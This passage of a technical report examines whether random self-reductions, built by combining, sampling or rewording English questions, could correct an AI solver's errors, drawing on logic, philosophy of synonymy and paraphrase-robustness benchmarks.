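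A solver's low average error on random pairs guarantees little about its error on the reduction's queries. Every combined query in the reduction starts with A, but only one in a million random pairs does. Each of these queries is therefore a million times more likely under the reduction than in a test on random pairs. With this density ratio, the solver's error on random pairs would have to be below 1 in 10 million to guarantee an error of at most 10% on the combined queries for every A.

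Yao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Language Model Inference with Instance Obfuscation*, combined texts in a similar way to try to hide a model's answers from the company running it. Their method puts another text b in front of the user's text x and sends the model both the joined text and b alone. The model returns a probability for each possible answer to each text, and the user compares them. In the paper's example, the probability of "yes" is 12% for b and 35% for the joined text, so the answer for x is probably yes.

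This is a rule of thumb rather than an exact recovery rule, and it made the model less accurate on all four benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.3% at deciding whether a text was positive or negative, and from 91.5% to 84.9% at deciding whether a sentence contained the answer to a question. The joined text also contains x in full, so the method needs a separate encoding step to hide the wording.

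A solver may also find combined questions harder than their parts. *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026) tests language models on pairs of statements joined by "and", "or" or "neither/nor". With "and", models often accept a pair because one statement is very plausible, even though the other is not. They do worst with "neither/nor", where they tend to pick plausible statements when the question asks for implausible ones. Exclusive or isn't in the benchmark, but it also requires a model to keep track of both statements and sometimes reverse its judgement of one.

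### Combinations of named facts

Some English questions do have an exact random self-reduction that hides the original question. The construction below is original to this report but uses only standard logic.

Let P be "the contract is signed" and Q be "the contract is dated". We can write the four possible cases as 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the first digit is 1 if P is true and the second is 1 if Q is true. Any yes/no question about P and Q has a four-bit truth table, which gives its answer in each case in that order. "P and Q" is 0001, because the answer is yes only in the last case. "P or Q" is 0111, and "exactly one of P and Q" is 0110. There are 16 such tables, and we can put each of them into English.

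To answer "P and Q" without asking it, we draw a random truth table, say 0110, and add it bit by bit to 0001, the table for "P and Q", with 1 + 1 = 0. The result is 0111. We ask the solver whether at least one of P and Q is true (0111) and whether exactly one is true (0110), then take the exclusive or of the answers. If P is "the contract is signed" and Q is "the contract is dated", both answers are yes for a contract that is signed but not dated. The exclusive or of two yeses is no, which is correct because P and Q are not both true.

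The rule works for every table because the facts select the same position in each one. In the example, the third bits of 0001, 0110 and 0111 are 0, 1 and 1, and adding the last two modulo 2 gives the first. Each query is uniform over the 16 tables, for the same reason as in arithmetic modulo 101. If the solver always gets one table wrong, the reduction fails for at most 2 of the 16 draws, and a vote over repeated draws corrects the mistake.

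The 16 tables are a small example of a Lindenbaum–Tarski algebra, in which statements count as the same element if each provably implies the other. For example, "P and Q" and "Q and P" are one element. The elements form a group under exclusive or. The solver receives sentences rather than elements, so the reduction should use one fixed wording for each table. Fixing the wording is easy for combinations of two named facts, but it is much harder to decide which sentences are equivalent in English generally.

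A table for n facts has 2ⁿ bits, so a table for 10 facts has 1,024 bits and a table for 20 has more than a million. Most of these tables have no short description, because there are far more tables than short descriptions.

We can shorten the questions by asking only whether an odd number of the statements on a list are true. Suppose P and R are true and Q is false, and we want to check P. We draw a random list, say Q and R, and add P to it. (If P were already on the list, we would remove it.) Then we ask whether an odd number of P, Q and R are true, and whether an odd number of Q and R are. The answers are no and yes, and since they differ, P is true. Each list on its own is uniformly random and takes only n bits to specify, one per statement. Coding theorists use the same method to recover single bits of a message from a damaged Hadamard codeword.

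But the solver then has to be very accurate on each fact. With 40 facts, a random list contains about 20 of them. If the solver judges each fact separately, makes independent mistakes 5% of the time and then counts correctly, it gets the odd-or-even question wrong about 44% of the time. The union bound for two queries requires an error rate below 25% on that question, so the error rate on each fact must be below about 1.7%.

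A fixed mistake about a fact is worse. Suppose the solver combines P and Q perfectly but wrongly believes that the signed, undated contract is unsigned. It answers every question as if the case were 00 instead of 10. The entries for these two cases differ in eight of the 16 tables, so the solver is wrong on half of them. Suppose we use the reduction to check P itself, which has the table 0011, and draw the random table 0110. Combining the two gives 0101, which is Q. The solver answers no to both 0110 and 0101, so we conclude that the contract is unsigned. Every other random table leads to the same false conclusion, because the solver's answers are consistent with one another.

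This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because a solver that is wrong on half the tables is not accurate enough for the guarantee to apply. But it means the reduction can only correct a solver that gets the facts right and mishandles some combinations of them. People who supervise AI usually worry more about mistakes on the facts themselves, such as whether the contract is fair. To correct those, the reduction would have to replace the facts with random ones.

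### Drawing a question at random

If the operation is a group operation, the random question r has to be uniform. The probability that x + r equals a given question y is the probability that r equals y − x, which can be the same for every x only if every value of r is equally likely.

No uniform distribution exists on an infinite set of strings. If every string had the same positive probability, say one in a million, then a million and one strings would have a total probability above 1. If every string had probability zero, the total would be zero. English has no longest sentence, so we have to limit the length of questions to draw them uniformly.

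With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 words. Almost all are gibberish. If about 20 words can plausibly come next at each step, about 20²⁰, or 10²⁶, of these strings read as English.

Claude Shannon's work on the predictability of English gives a rough check on this guess. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) reports that Shannon estimated that printed English carries 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter, for passages of 100 letters. Twenty words have about 100 letters, so they carry 60 to 130 bits, which corresponds to 10¹⁸ to 10³⁹ typical passages. The estimate of 10²⁶ lies within this range. It leaves out many grammatical but unlikely sentences, so the true number of possible sentences may be much higher.

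One way to draw a sentence uniformly is rejection sampling, which draws random strings until one is English. With 10²⁶ sentences among 10⁹⁴ strings, this takes about 10⁶⁸ attempts on average. Even if 1,000 words could come next at each step, it would take about 10³⁴ attempts.

In *PAC Learning to Sample*, Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) study algorithms that receive random valid strings from an unknown language and must learn to produce new ones almost uniformly. They prove that this is possible for some languages where rejection sampling would take exponentially long. But if certain digital signature schemes are secure, there are families of languages for which no efficient algorithm can learn to do this, even though an algorithm can sample efficiently from any language in the family once the language is known. For example, if the valid strings are messages with their signatures, producing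 a new one from examples amounts to forgery.

English might be one of the easier languages, but nobody could give the algorithm the examples it needs. Kalavasis and colleagues assume examples drawn uniformly from the language, while in any collection of real text some sentences are far more common than others.

Suppose someone had a complete list of the 10²⁶ sentences and removed those that are not definitely true or false. In principle, the reduction with odd and even numbers could then randomize the facts too, because it could use every remaining statement. But a wrong belief about one statement would still make the solver wrong on half of all lists, and each query would contain about half of the statements, far too many to write down.

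### Samples from a corpus or a language model

A random self-reduction doesn't always need uniform queries, so we could try a distribution that is easier to sample, such as drawing r from a corpus (a large collection of real questions). This distribution doesn't depend on x, and the solver's error on it is easy to estimate if someone has checked the answers to a sample.

The difficulty starts when we combine r with x. A corpus of real questions contains few that ask whether exactly one of two unrelated statements is true, and probably none that include the particular x we care about. We therefore can't infer from good results on the corpus how accurate the solver is on the combined questions. We could add random combinations to the corpus, but those that contain x would still be very rare.

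A language model can produce questions that are not in any corpus. It generates text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and sampling one at random according to those probabilities. For a given set of instructions, the distribution of questions is fixed, but it is usually far from uniform, even when the model is instructed to choose uniformly.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It gave 42 in 78% of the calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. For numbers from 1 to 10, it gave 7 in 97% of calls.

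A model can fail to sample from a distribution that it can describe accurately. Jang and colleagues measured how much probability would have to be moved to turn the model's distribution into the requested one. This share averaged 52% over five tasks when GPT-4o drew one value at a time, but only 3% when it described the whole distribution in a single answer.

Newer and larger models also fail at this. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. When asked for one value at a time, in 1,000 separate requests per distribution, ten of the models failed the statistical test on all 15. The models did somewhat better when they produced all 1,000 values in one response, but the median model still passed only 7% of the tests. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) finds that changing the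 order of the options in the prompt changes which options models favour.

The training that turns a model into an assistant is part of the cause. Jang and colleagues compared three assistant models with their base models. The base models were off by about 20% on average, and the assistants by 34% to 54%. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of next tokens a model chooses between. Assistant training typically cut this number to between a half and a fifth of its earlier value, and at the start of a response it could fall from 12 to 1.2. If these last two numbers held for 20 tokens, the base model would effectively choose among about 4 × 10²¹ texts and the assistant among about 38.

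A base model is therefore a better source of random questions than an assistant. This matters for voting because if a model returns the same question r in 78% of runs, most of the votes are copies of one another.

Zhao and colleagues note that developers who need random numbers usually have the model write code that calls an ordinary random number generator, which current models can do easily. The same approach works for any written list of questions, but it can't draw uniformly from all English questions, because nobody has a list of them. Even a perfect sampler would provide only r, and a random self-reduction also needs a way to combine r with x that hides x.

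### Adding embedding vectors

We could also try to combine questions using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network assigns to a word or sentence. Texts with similar meanings usually get similar vectors. To combine x and r, we would add their embeddings and look for the question whose embedding is closest to the sum.

Adding word embeddings sometimes gives sensible results. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) reports that the vectors for "Russian" and "river" add up to a vector close to the one for "Volga River". The paper explains that the vectors behave like logarithms of probabilities, so adding them multiplies the probabilities. This makes addition work like "and", since words that often appear near both "Russian" and "river" get a high product, while words that appear near only one get a low product.

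*Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (2021) shows that a weighted average works like "or". For example, the vector for "case" should be close to an average of the vectors for "box" and "instance", with the more frequent word counting for more. Neither "and" nor "or" gives us what we need, since the answer to "A and B" or "A or B" doesn't always determine the answer to A. Subtracting the vector of r from the sum recovers the vector of x, which represents the question rather than its answer.

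Researchers have looked for similar rules for whole sentences. *Deductive Additivity for Planning of Natural Language Proofs* (2023) proposes that the sum of the vectors for two premises should be closer to a conclusion that follows from them than to any statement that doesn't. *Set-Theoretic Compositionality of Sentence Embeddings* (Bansal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 networks on the overlap, difference and union of sentences. In one example, the first sentence is about Emma enjoying a walk in the park and taking photographs, and the second is about her walking in the park and admiring the flowers. The overlap is that Emma walked in the park, and its vector should be at least as similar to each of the two sentences as they are to each other.

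Sentence-BERT, an older type of network built for comparing sentences, met these criteria more consistently than the newer large language models. But even a network that met them perfectly would not give us a recovery rule, because the criteria only require some vectors to be closer together than others, and an answer can depend on whether a single word is "fair" or "unfair".

*Bridging Continuous and Discrete Spaces* (2023) reports that small neural networks trained to merge two sentences, or to find the difference between them, do better than adding or subtracting the sentences' vectors. But a trained network does not in general have an exact inverse, so using one gives up the invertibility that made vector addition attractive.

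We also can't draw embeddings uniformly at random, because they consist of real numbers and there is no uniform distribution over all real vectors. The same problem arises for permanents of real matrices. We could round the coordinates to whole numbers and add them modulo a prime. The sum of x's vector and a uniformly random vector would then be uniform, but it would almost never be the embedding of a question. Even if we kept only the sign of each coordinate, a vector with 768 coordinates, a common size, could take about 10²³¹ values, compared with perhaps 10²⁶ sentences of 20 words. We could ask the solver the question whose embedding is nearest to the sum, but its answer would no longer have any known relation to the answer to x.

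## Rewording one question: whether two sentences ever ask exactly the same thing

Rewording is the most natural way to vary an English question, but small changes in wording often change the question's meaning. If every version had the same correct answer, we could return the solver's answer to a reworded version unchanged.

Suppose researchers gave a new drug to 5,000 heart patients over the age of 65 and a placebo to another 5,000. After a year, 250 patients on the drug and 300 on the placebo had died. If the drug did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. By convention, researchers call anything below 5% statistically significant, so many readers would answer yes to the question "Did the trial show that the drug reduces deaths?" Here are five ways to reword it:

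| Rewording | What changes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial show that the drug makes people less likely to die? | Scope: "people" includes the young and the healthy, who were not in the trial | Probably no |
| Did the trial confirm that the drug reduces deaths? | Presupposition: "confirm" takes for granted that there was already some evidence | Unclear if this was the first trial |
| Did the trial show that the drug makes a real difference to deaths? | Vagueness: the death rate fell from 6% to 5%, and nobody has fixed what counts as a real difference | Open to dispute |
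| Did the trial prove that the drug reduces deaths? | Evidential standard: one result at the 3% level is thin evidence for a proof | Probably no |
| Was it deaths that the trial showed the drug to reduce? | Emphasis: the question now contrasts deaths with something else, such as hospital stays | Yes |

The change of emphasis mostly affects what the question suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* credits Grice, a British philosopher of language, with distinguishing what a sentence means from what people convey by using it. Someone who says "He has not been convicted of a crime yet" may suggest that a conviction is coming, but the sentence doesn't mean that.

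Rewording a question can change the reply even if it changes only what the question suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a job applicant with a 40% chance of success, and so a 60% chance of failure. People are more inclined to expect a good outcome when they hear the chance of success. In the drug trial, "deaths fell by a sixth" and "survival rose from 94% to 95%" describe the same result, but a reader may find only one of them impressive.

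A more cautious method would swap only synonyms, such as "medicine" for "drug". Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether even that preserves the meaning.

### Goodman, Quine and their critics

In 1949 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that no two expressions have exactly the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) sets out the argument. Goodman wanted to explain a term's meaning by its extension, the set of things it applies to. "Unicorn" and "centaur" differ in meaning even though both apply to nothing, so he also compared the extensions of longer phrases that contain the terms. "Unicorn picture" and "centaur picture" apply to different pictures, so by this test the two words differ in meaning.

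The same test separates every pair of expressions. The phrase "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" is a bachelor description but not an unmarried-man description, and we can build a similar phrase from "drug" and "medicine". Goodman accepted this result and concluded that likeness of meaning is a matter of degree. Two terms are more alike if only contrived phrases like this one separate them.

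That is a weak objection to swapping synonyms in the question about the trial. The contrived phrase shows only that we would classify a piece of text differently, and the number of patients who died doesn't depend on how we classify text.

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) complained instead that nobody had explained synonymy without relying on something equally unclear. Dictionaries don't explain it, because a lexicographer who defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is reporting that people already use the two as synonyms.

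Quine then considered whether two expressions are synonymous if swapping them never makes a true sentence false. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to exactly the same animals. In a language that only describes which things have which properties, they would then pass this test despite differing in meaning. Adding the word "necessarily" to the language would make them fail, since creatures with hearts do not necessarily have kidneys. But "necessarily" here has to mean "true because of what the words mean", as in "bachelors are necessarily unmarried", so the test assumes the idea of synonymy it was supposed to explain.

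Another proposal was that two statements are synonymous if the same evidence supports both. Quine objected that evidence never bears on a statement in isolation. The 250 deaths count in the drug's favour only if we assume, among other things, that the two groups of patients were similar and that the death records are complete.

Grice and Strawson (1956), in *In Defense of a Dogma*, replied that we can compare the two statements under the same assumptions. By this standard, "the drug reduces deaths" and "the medicine reduces deaths" are synonymous if every possible result supports both to the same degree. They offered this only to show that Quine's view of evidence left room for synonymy, and did not defend it as a full account.

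They argued mainly that a notion can make sense without a strict definition. Philosophers largely agree on which statements are true by virtue of meaning, in new cases as well as familiar ones. Ordinary talk also depends on sameness of meaning. If it makes sense to ask what a sentence means, then two sentences are synonymous when every true answer for one is also true for the other. Someone who calls synonymy senseless must therefore also call the question "What does it mean?" senseless.

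Goodman would not have accepted the starting point. In a 1947 letter to Quine and Morton White, he wrote that he could not tell whether a given sentence was true by virtue of its meaning, because he had no criteria for deciding, even implicit ones.

Grice and Strawson have the better case that synonymy exists, since translators and dictionary editors could hardly work without it. But a random self-reduction needs an exact rule, and broad agreement among speakers doesn't provide one. Grice and Strawson themselves say that usage does not settle every application of a word, such as whether a point of green light counts as "extended".

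According to *Cognitive synonymy* (Berto and Hornischer, 2023), linguists often regard absolute synonymy as merely theoretical because nobody can test whether two expressions are interchangeable in all contexts. They work with a looser notion that depends on the speaker. For most zoologists, "groundhogs are rodents" and "woodchucks are rodents" play the same role in thought, because they know that both words refer to the same animal. Someone who doesn't know this would treat the sentences as separate claims. People's judgements about which questions are equivalent will therefore depend partly on what they know about the subject.

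### Synonyms inside reports of belief

In 1950 Benson Mates found a kind of sentence in which swapping synonyms seems to turn a truth into a falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* illustrates it with these two sentences:

- Nobody doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that lawyers are wealthy.
- Nobody doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that attorneys are wealthy.

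The sentence that uses only "lawyers" is true, but the one with "attorneys" is false if even one person has the doubt, and some philosophers do. We can write such a pair for any two synonyms. *Mates and the hierarchy* (Rattan and Durand, 2022) quotes Hilary Putnam's 1954 conclusion that, if we take the argument seriously, no two different terms are synonyms.

Alonzo Church replied in the same year with an argument from translation. German has no single word for "fortnight", so a translator has to write the German for "a period of fourteen days". If the two sentences above used "fortnight" and "a period of fourteen days" as their synonyms, both would translate into the same German sentence. That sentence can't be both true and false, so Church concluded that the English sentences don't differ in truth value either. In his view, people who think they doubt something about fortnights actually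 doubt something about the English word.

Tyler Burge objected that these two doubts are hard to separate. Everyone knows that the word "attorney" applies to exactly the attorneys, so a doubt about the word should lead back to a doubt about attorneys. According to the encyclopedia, this step works only for someone who already knows what "attorney" means, though Church never explained how a person who understands both words could have the doubt about them.

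Rattan and Durand instead distinguish several strengths of synonymy. Two words with the same ordinary sense are interchangeable in simple sentences but can still differ in sentences about what people believe about other people's beliefs. If Rattan and Durand are right, we can swap "drug" and "medicine" in the question about the trial, but not in every question about what people doubt.

Few questions contain two layers of belief, but one layer is enough to cause disagreement. Suppose a patient knows that she has high blood pressure but has never heard the word "hypertension". Does she believe that she has hypertension? Church's principle implies that she does, but some people would say she doesn't.

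Fine and Williamson (2026), in *A Debate on Hyperintensionalism*, agree that "furze" and "gorse", two names for the same prickly shrub, have the same meaning. Yet "furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is gorse" sounds true, and "furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is furze" sounds false. Williamson argues that the sentences have the same meaning, and that people wrongly reject the second because it would be an unhelpful answer to the question "why?" Fine replies that the pair "furze" and "gorse" does not mean the same as the pair "furze" and "furze", even though the two words have the same meaning.

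A human judge asked both sentences as yes/no questions would probably answer yes to one and no to the other. In Williamson's view, the judge has made a mistake, while in Fine's, the swap may have changed the question. A protocol that treats the judge's answers as the truth would have to accept both.

Fine also gives an example of two logically equivalent sentences that are not interchangeable. "Johnny is having ice cream" is true in the same circumstances as "Johnny is having ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate". But if someone tells Johnny "You may have ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate", he will conclude that he may have chocolate, which "You may have ice cream" doesn't allow. So a program that replaced parts of a question with logically equivalent ones could change the answer.

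### Chains of close rewordings

We could get more variety by rewording a question repeatedly, but small differences in meaning can add up. For example, "Did the trial show that the drug reduces deaths?" could become "Did the trial indicate that …?", then "Did the trial suggest that …?", and finally "Did the trial hint that …?" If a small trial had 12 deaths on the drug and 15 on the placebo, the answer to the first question would be no, but the answer to the last might be yes.

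Berto and Hornischer discuss this problem as "dead parrot" series, named after a Monty Python sketch in which a customer keeps finding new ways to say that a parrot has died. Each sentence in such a series is close in meaning to the next, but the first is not close to the last.

A theorem by Hannes Leitgeb shows that "close enough" is also difficult to combine with logic. It concerns a relation of closeness between sentences that satisfies four conditions:

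- Every sentence is close to itself, and if A is close to B, then B is close to A.
- Some chain of close sentences, perhaps a long one, connects any two sentences.
- No sentence that logic makes true is close to one that logic makes false.
- Closeness survives "not", "and" and "or". If A is close to B and C is close to D, for example, then "A and C" is close to "B and D".

Each condition looks reasonable, but no relation satisfies all four. Exclusive or gives a quick way to see why. Let A be always true and C always false, and suppose a single sentence B connects them. Now compare

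A xor B xor B with B xor B xor C.

The two Bs cancel in both combinations, so the left one is always true, like A, and the right one is always false, like C. But each part on the left is close to the corresponding part on the right, since A is close to B, B to itself, and B to C. We can build exclusive or from "not", "and" and "or", so the two combinations must also be close, which contradicts the third condition. For a longer chain, we include each sentence between the ends twice.

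This matters for a recovery rule that combines answers with exclusive or, because replacing each statement with a close one can reverse the result, even if every replacement looks harmless. Having the same correct answer is a safer standard because it holds across a chain of rewordings. If A and B have the same answer, and so do B and C, then A and C do too.

### Same meaning and same answer

A recovery rule requires only that two questions have the same correct answer, or answers that differ in a known way. Quine remarks that for most purposes it is enough that two expressions apply to the same things. If every creature with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa, the questions "Does this animal have a heart?" and "Does this animal have a kidney?" have the same answer for every animal, although they differ in meaning. A biologist who knows this general rule can confirm that the answers match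 without examining the animal.

Dates and quantities are often this easy. "How many patients on the drug died?" and "What percentage of patients on the drug died?" have different answers, 250 and 5. But the group had 5,000 patients, so we can multiply the percentage by 50 to get the number of deaths. The rule follows from arithmetic, and we can verify it without knowing how many patients died.

Reversing a question also works if the "not" goes in the right place. "Did the trial fail to show that the drug reduces deaths?" has the opposite answer to the original question, but "Did the trial show that the drug does not reduce deaths?" may not. For the small trial with 12 and 15 deaths, the answer to both the original question and this last one is no, because the trial was too small to show whether the drug reduces deaths.

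Two questions can have the same answer for reasons that don't help us find it. *Saying the Same Thing* (2026) argues that there are endless pairs of sentences that are true in exactly the same possible circumstances but say different things. Berto and Hornischer use the pair "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" and "7 + 5 = 12", which are both true in all circumstances. As questions, they always have the same answer, but we know this only because we already know that each is true.

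When we reword a question of judgement, we usually can't be sure that the answer stays the same. Suppose someone rewords "Is this contract fair?" as "Would a reasonable person sign this contract?" A reasonable person might sign an unfair contract if the alternatives were worse. To find out whether the two answers agree for this contract, we would have to answer both questions, and then we would no longer need the reduction.

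Sameness of meaning would avoid this, because it would guarantee that two wordings have the same answer before anyone had found it (apart from disputed cases such as reports of belief). The arguments about synonymy therefore matter here, even though the recovery rule does not mention meaning. For hearts and kidneys, a general fact guarantees the same answer, and for percentages, arithmetic does. Nobody has a comparable rule for fairness, so we have to rely on people's judgement that two wordings mean the same.

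We could test a rewording method on questions whose answers we already know. If 100 independently sampled rewordings all keep the answer, we can be about 95% confident that the method fails less than 3% of the time. To lower this limit to 0.1%, we would need about 3,000 rewordings with no failures. Even then, the result applies only to questions like those in the test. People most want corrected answers to questions whose answers they don't know, and these questions may also be the hardest to reword.

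### What inexact rewording costs

Suppose a reduction sends three reworded questions to the solver and needs all three answers to be right. If each rewording has a 3% chance of changing the answer, the chance that at least one does is at most 9%, by the union bound. It is exactly 9% if no two rewordings ever fail together, and about 8.7% (1 − 0.97³) if the failures are independent. A perfect solver would not lower this chance, because the rewording changes the answer before the solver receives the question.

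If the solver answers a reworded question wrongly with probability d, each rewording changes the answer with probability e, and the reduction makes k queries, the chance of failure is at most k(d + e). With three queries, a solver that is wrong 0.05% of the time adds at most 0.15 percentage points, while rewordings that change the answer 3% of the time add up to 9, so a more accurate solver would hardly improve the result.

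The more queries a reduction makes, the more likely it is that at least one rewording will change the answer. Correcting a polynomial of degree 40 takes 41 queries. If each query depended on a rewording with a 3% failure rate, and the failures were independent, all 41 rewordings would preserve the answer only about 29% of the time.

Rewording does less damage if the answer to each version is enough by itself and we take a majority vote. With three independent rewordings and a perfect solver, a yes/no vote is wrong only if at least two rewordings have changed the answer, which happens about 0.26% of the time. But rewordings of the same question often share the same error. If a language model tends to replace "show" with "prove", most of its versions will require too much evidence, and adding more votes will not correct this.

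The 97% figure may also be an average over many questions. It could mean that 3% of each question's rewordings change its answer, or that rewording never changes the answer for 97% of questions and always changes it for the other 3%. In the second case, voting always fails on that 3%. The rewording step, like the solver, is then reliable on average but has no guarantee for each question.

Even a perfect method, which drew a random sentence from all those that ask exactly the given question, would never produce a different question. It could correct mistakes that depend on the wording, but a solver that misread the trial's results could give the same wrong answer to every version.

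## Rewritten test questions: how rewording moves a model away from what it was trained on

A model can fail on a reworded question that asks exactly the same thing as the original, because the model may have been trained on little text worded that way. How much the error can grow depends on the density ratio, which was also a problem earlier for questions that combine two statements.

### The density-ratio bound

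Let P be the distribution on which someone measured the solver's average-case error d, and let Q be the query distribution. Suppose that no question is more than c times as likely under Q as under P. If E is the set of questions that the solver gets wrong, its error on the queries is

Q(E) = sum of Q(y) over all y in E ≤ sum of c · P(y) over all y in E = c · P(E) = cd.

With d = 0.1% and c = 50, the solver gets at most 5% of the queries wrong. With c = 10,000, the bound is 1,000%, which rules nothing out.

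We can't improve the bound without knowing more about the solver. Suppose a test draws from 100,000 equally likely questions and the solver is wrong on 100 of them. A reduction that draws from only 2,000 of these questions makes each one 50 times as likely. If all 100 mistakes are among the 2,000, the solver's error rate on the queries is exactly 5%. If the reduction draws from only ten questions, c is 10,000 and the solver may be wrong on all ten.

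The ratio c is at least 1 because the probabilities under P and Q each add up to 1, and it equals 1 only if P and Q are the same. In a true random self-reduction, the query distribution is the same for every input, so developers can train and test the solver on exactly that distribution, which gives c = 1.

Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a weaker condition that would also be enough. In a "smooth" reduction, the queries may depend on the given question as long as the uniform distribution dominates the query distribution, meaning that one value of c works for every question. A smooth reduction with k queries fails with probability at most kcd, so a reduction for English questions would still need a small c.

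The probabilities of texts differ so much that a small c is hard to get. A language model's probability for a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and researchers usually take its natural logarithm, measured in nats. Replacing ten words with synonyms that are each 7.4 times rarer lowers the log probability by 20 nats, which is a ratio of e²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁸. If a reduction used the rare wording as often as the test used the common one, the bound would be useless unless d was below about 2 in a billion.

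Rewording also raises c as combining statements did, because every query is about x, which may be a tiny part of the test. The density ratio is this effect multiplied by the difference in how often the reduction and the test use a given wording of x. If some wording is 50 times as common among the reduction's queries as among the test's versions of x, and x is one test question in a million, then c is 50 million.

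Experiments on reworded benchmarks average over many questions, so they measure only the effect of the wording.

### Accuracy and the probability of the wording

A large density ratio allows many errors but doesn't cause them, since a model may answer questions with rare wordings as accurately as those with common ones.

*Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. et al., 2026) provides the most direct test, using GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each problem in common words and in rare ones, and three annotators discarded any problem whose versions differed in meaning, which left about 740 pairs. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.5% of the problems in common words but only 63.6% in rare words. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B also scored about eight points lower on the rare-word versions.

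The rare versions were also harder to read, at a sixth-grade rather than a fourth-grade level, so rarity may not be the only cause. The scores are also strangely low. GPT-4o-mini solved 68.7% of the problems in common words, but *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports 94.2% for the same model on the original benchmark. Something else about the experiment must have lowered the scores on both versions, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other tests.

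Older studies used perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022) treats it as a stand-in for how often similar text occurs in the training data. In its tests, the model OPT 175B's scores for sorting news articles by topic varied by over 30 points between hand-written prompts. Prompts with lower perplexity tended to do better, and choosing prompts with low perplexity raised scores by about two points on average. *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting* (2024) found the same tendency on most tasks, but not on the news articles.

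*Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (2024) found no correlation between performance and changes in a prompt's length, word order or vocabulary. But those changes measure how far a rewording is from the original, and a very different rewording can be more common in the training data than the original. The finding therefore doesn't rule out that models do worse on wording that is rare in their training data.

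More likely wording doesn't always improve accuracy, either. In some multiple-choice tests, the model's answer is the option with the highest log-likelihood. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) replaced each option with its most likely paraphrase, which raised the log-likelihood of right and wrong options almost equally. For a small model on easy science questions in English, the wrong options gained slightly more (1.79 against 1.50), and accuracy fell by 1.9 points. On harder questions in Spanish, the right options gained slightly more, and accuracy rose by 4 points.

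Models trained to reason before they answer depend less on familiarity. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested language models on tasks such as simple ciphers and linked their accuracy to how common the task, the input and the output were. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), found that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was much less sensitive to how common the task was. The effect returned on harder tasks, and o1 also used more tokens on some rare tasks.

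Rewriting by a language model can even make a text more typical. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three AI systems rewrite personal stories and measured perplexity with GPT-2, an older model. Perplexity fell from 22.8 to 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites and by less for those of Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4's reduction would make a 30-token passage about 2,000 times as likely under GPT-2. So we can't assume that rewording always moves a question towards rarer text. The direction depends on who rewords it and on the original text.

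### What rewording does to benchmark scores

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks in July 2026. GPT-4.1-mini reworded the questions, and two automatic checks removed rewordings that seemed to change the meaning. The models always chose the most likely next token, to minimize randomness in the results.

On GSM8K, every model did worse on average across the wordings than on the original, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. These are some of the results, in per cent:

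| Model | Original wording | Average over wordings | Majority vote over wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80.6 | 77.3 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.8 | 71.4 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0 | 89.7 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.2 | 87.0 | 91.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.2 | 88.9 | 92.4 |

The last column shows the result a supervisor would get by using rewording as a makeshift self-reduction. Voting recovered most of the loss from rewording, but 12 of the 13 models still did slightly worse than when asked the original question once. Rewording rarely helps when a model doesn't know a fact. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure facts, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on the original wording and 38.4% with the vote.

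The averages also don't show the many changes in both directions. In the worst case, the model's answer to the original wording differed from its majority answer on about 23% of the questions.

In a larger study, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, the same group (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's accessibility as the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly. For the median model, accessibility was strictly between 0 and 1, meaning that correctness depended on the wording, for 55% of the questions in TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, 37% in the exam benchmark MMLU, and 20% to 24% in GSM8K.

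A vote works only where accessibility is above one half. For the median model, the result on the original wording was the opposite of the result on most wordings for about 15% of TruthfulQA questions and 11% of MMLU questions. The model got some of these questions right as originally written but wrong in most other versions, so a vote would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Varying the wording is more useful if someone can check the answers. Five different wordings produced at least one right answer 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points more often than five attempts at the same wording. One right answer out of five is enough for a discrete logarithm, because anyone can recognize it, but a supervisor asking something like whether a contract is fair would have no way to pick the right answer from the five.

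### Separating the causes

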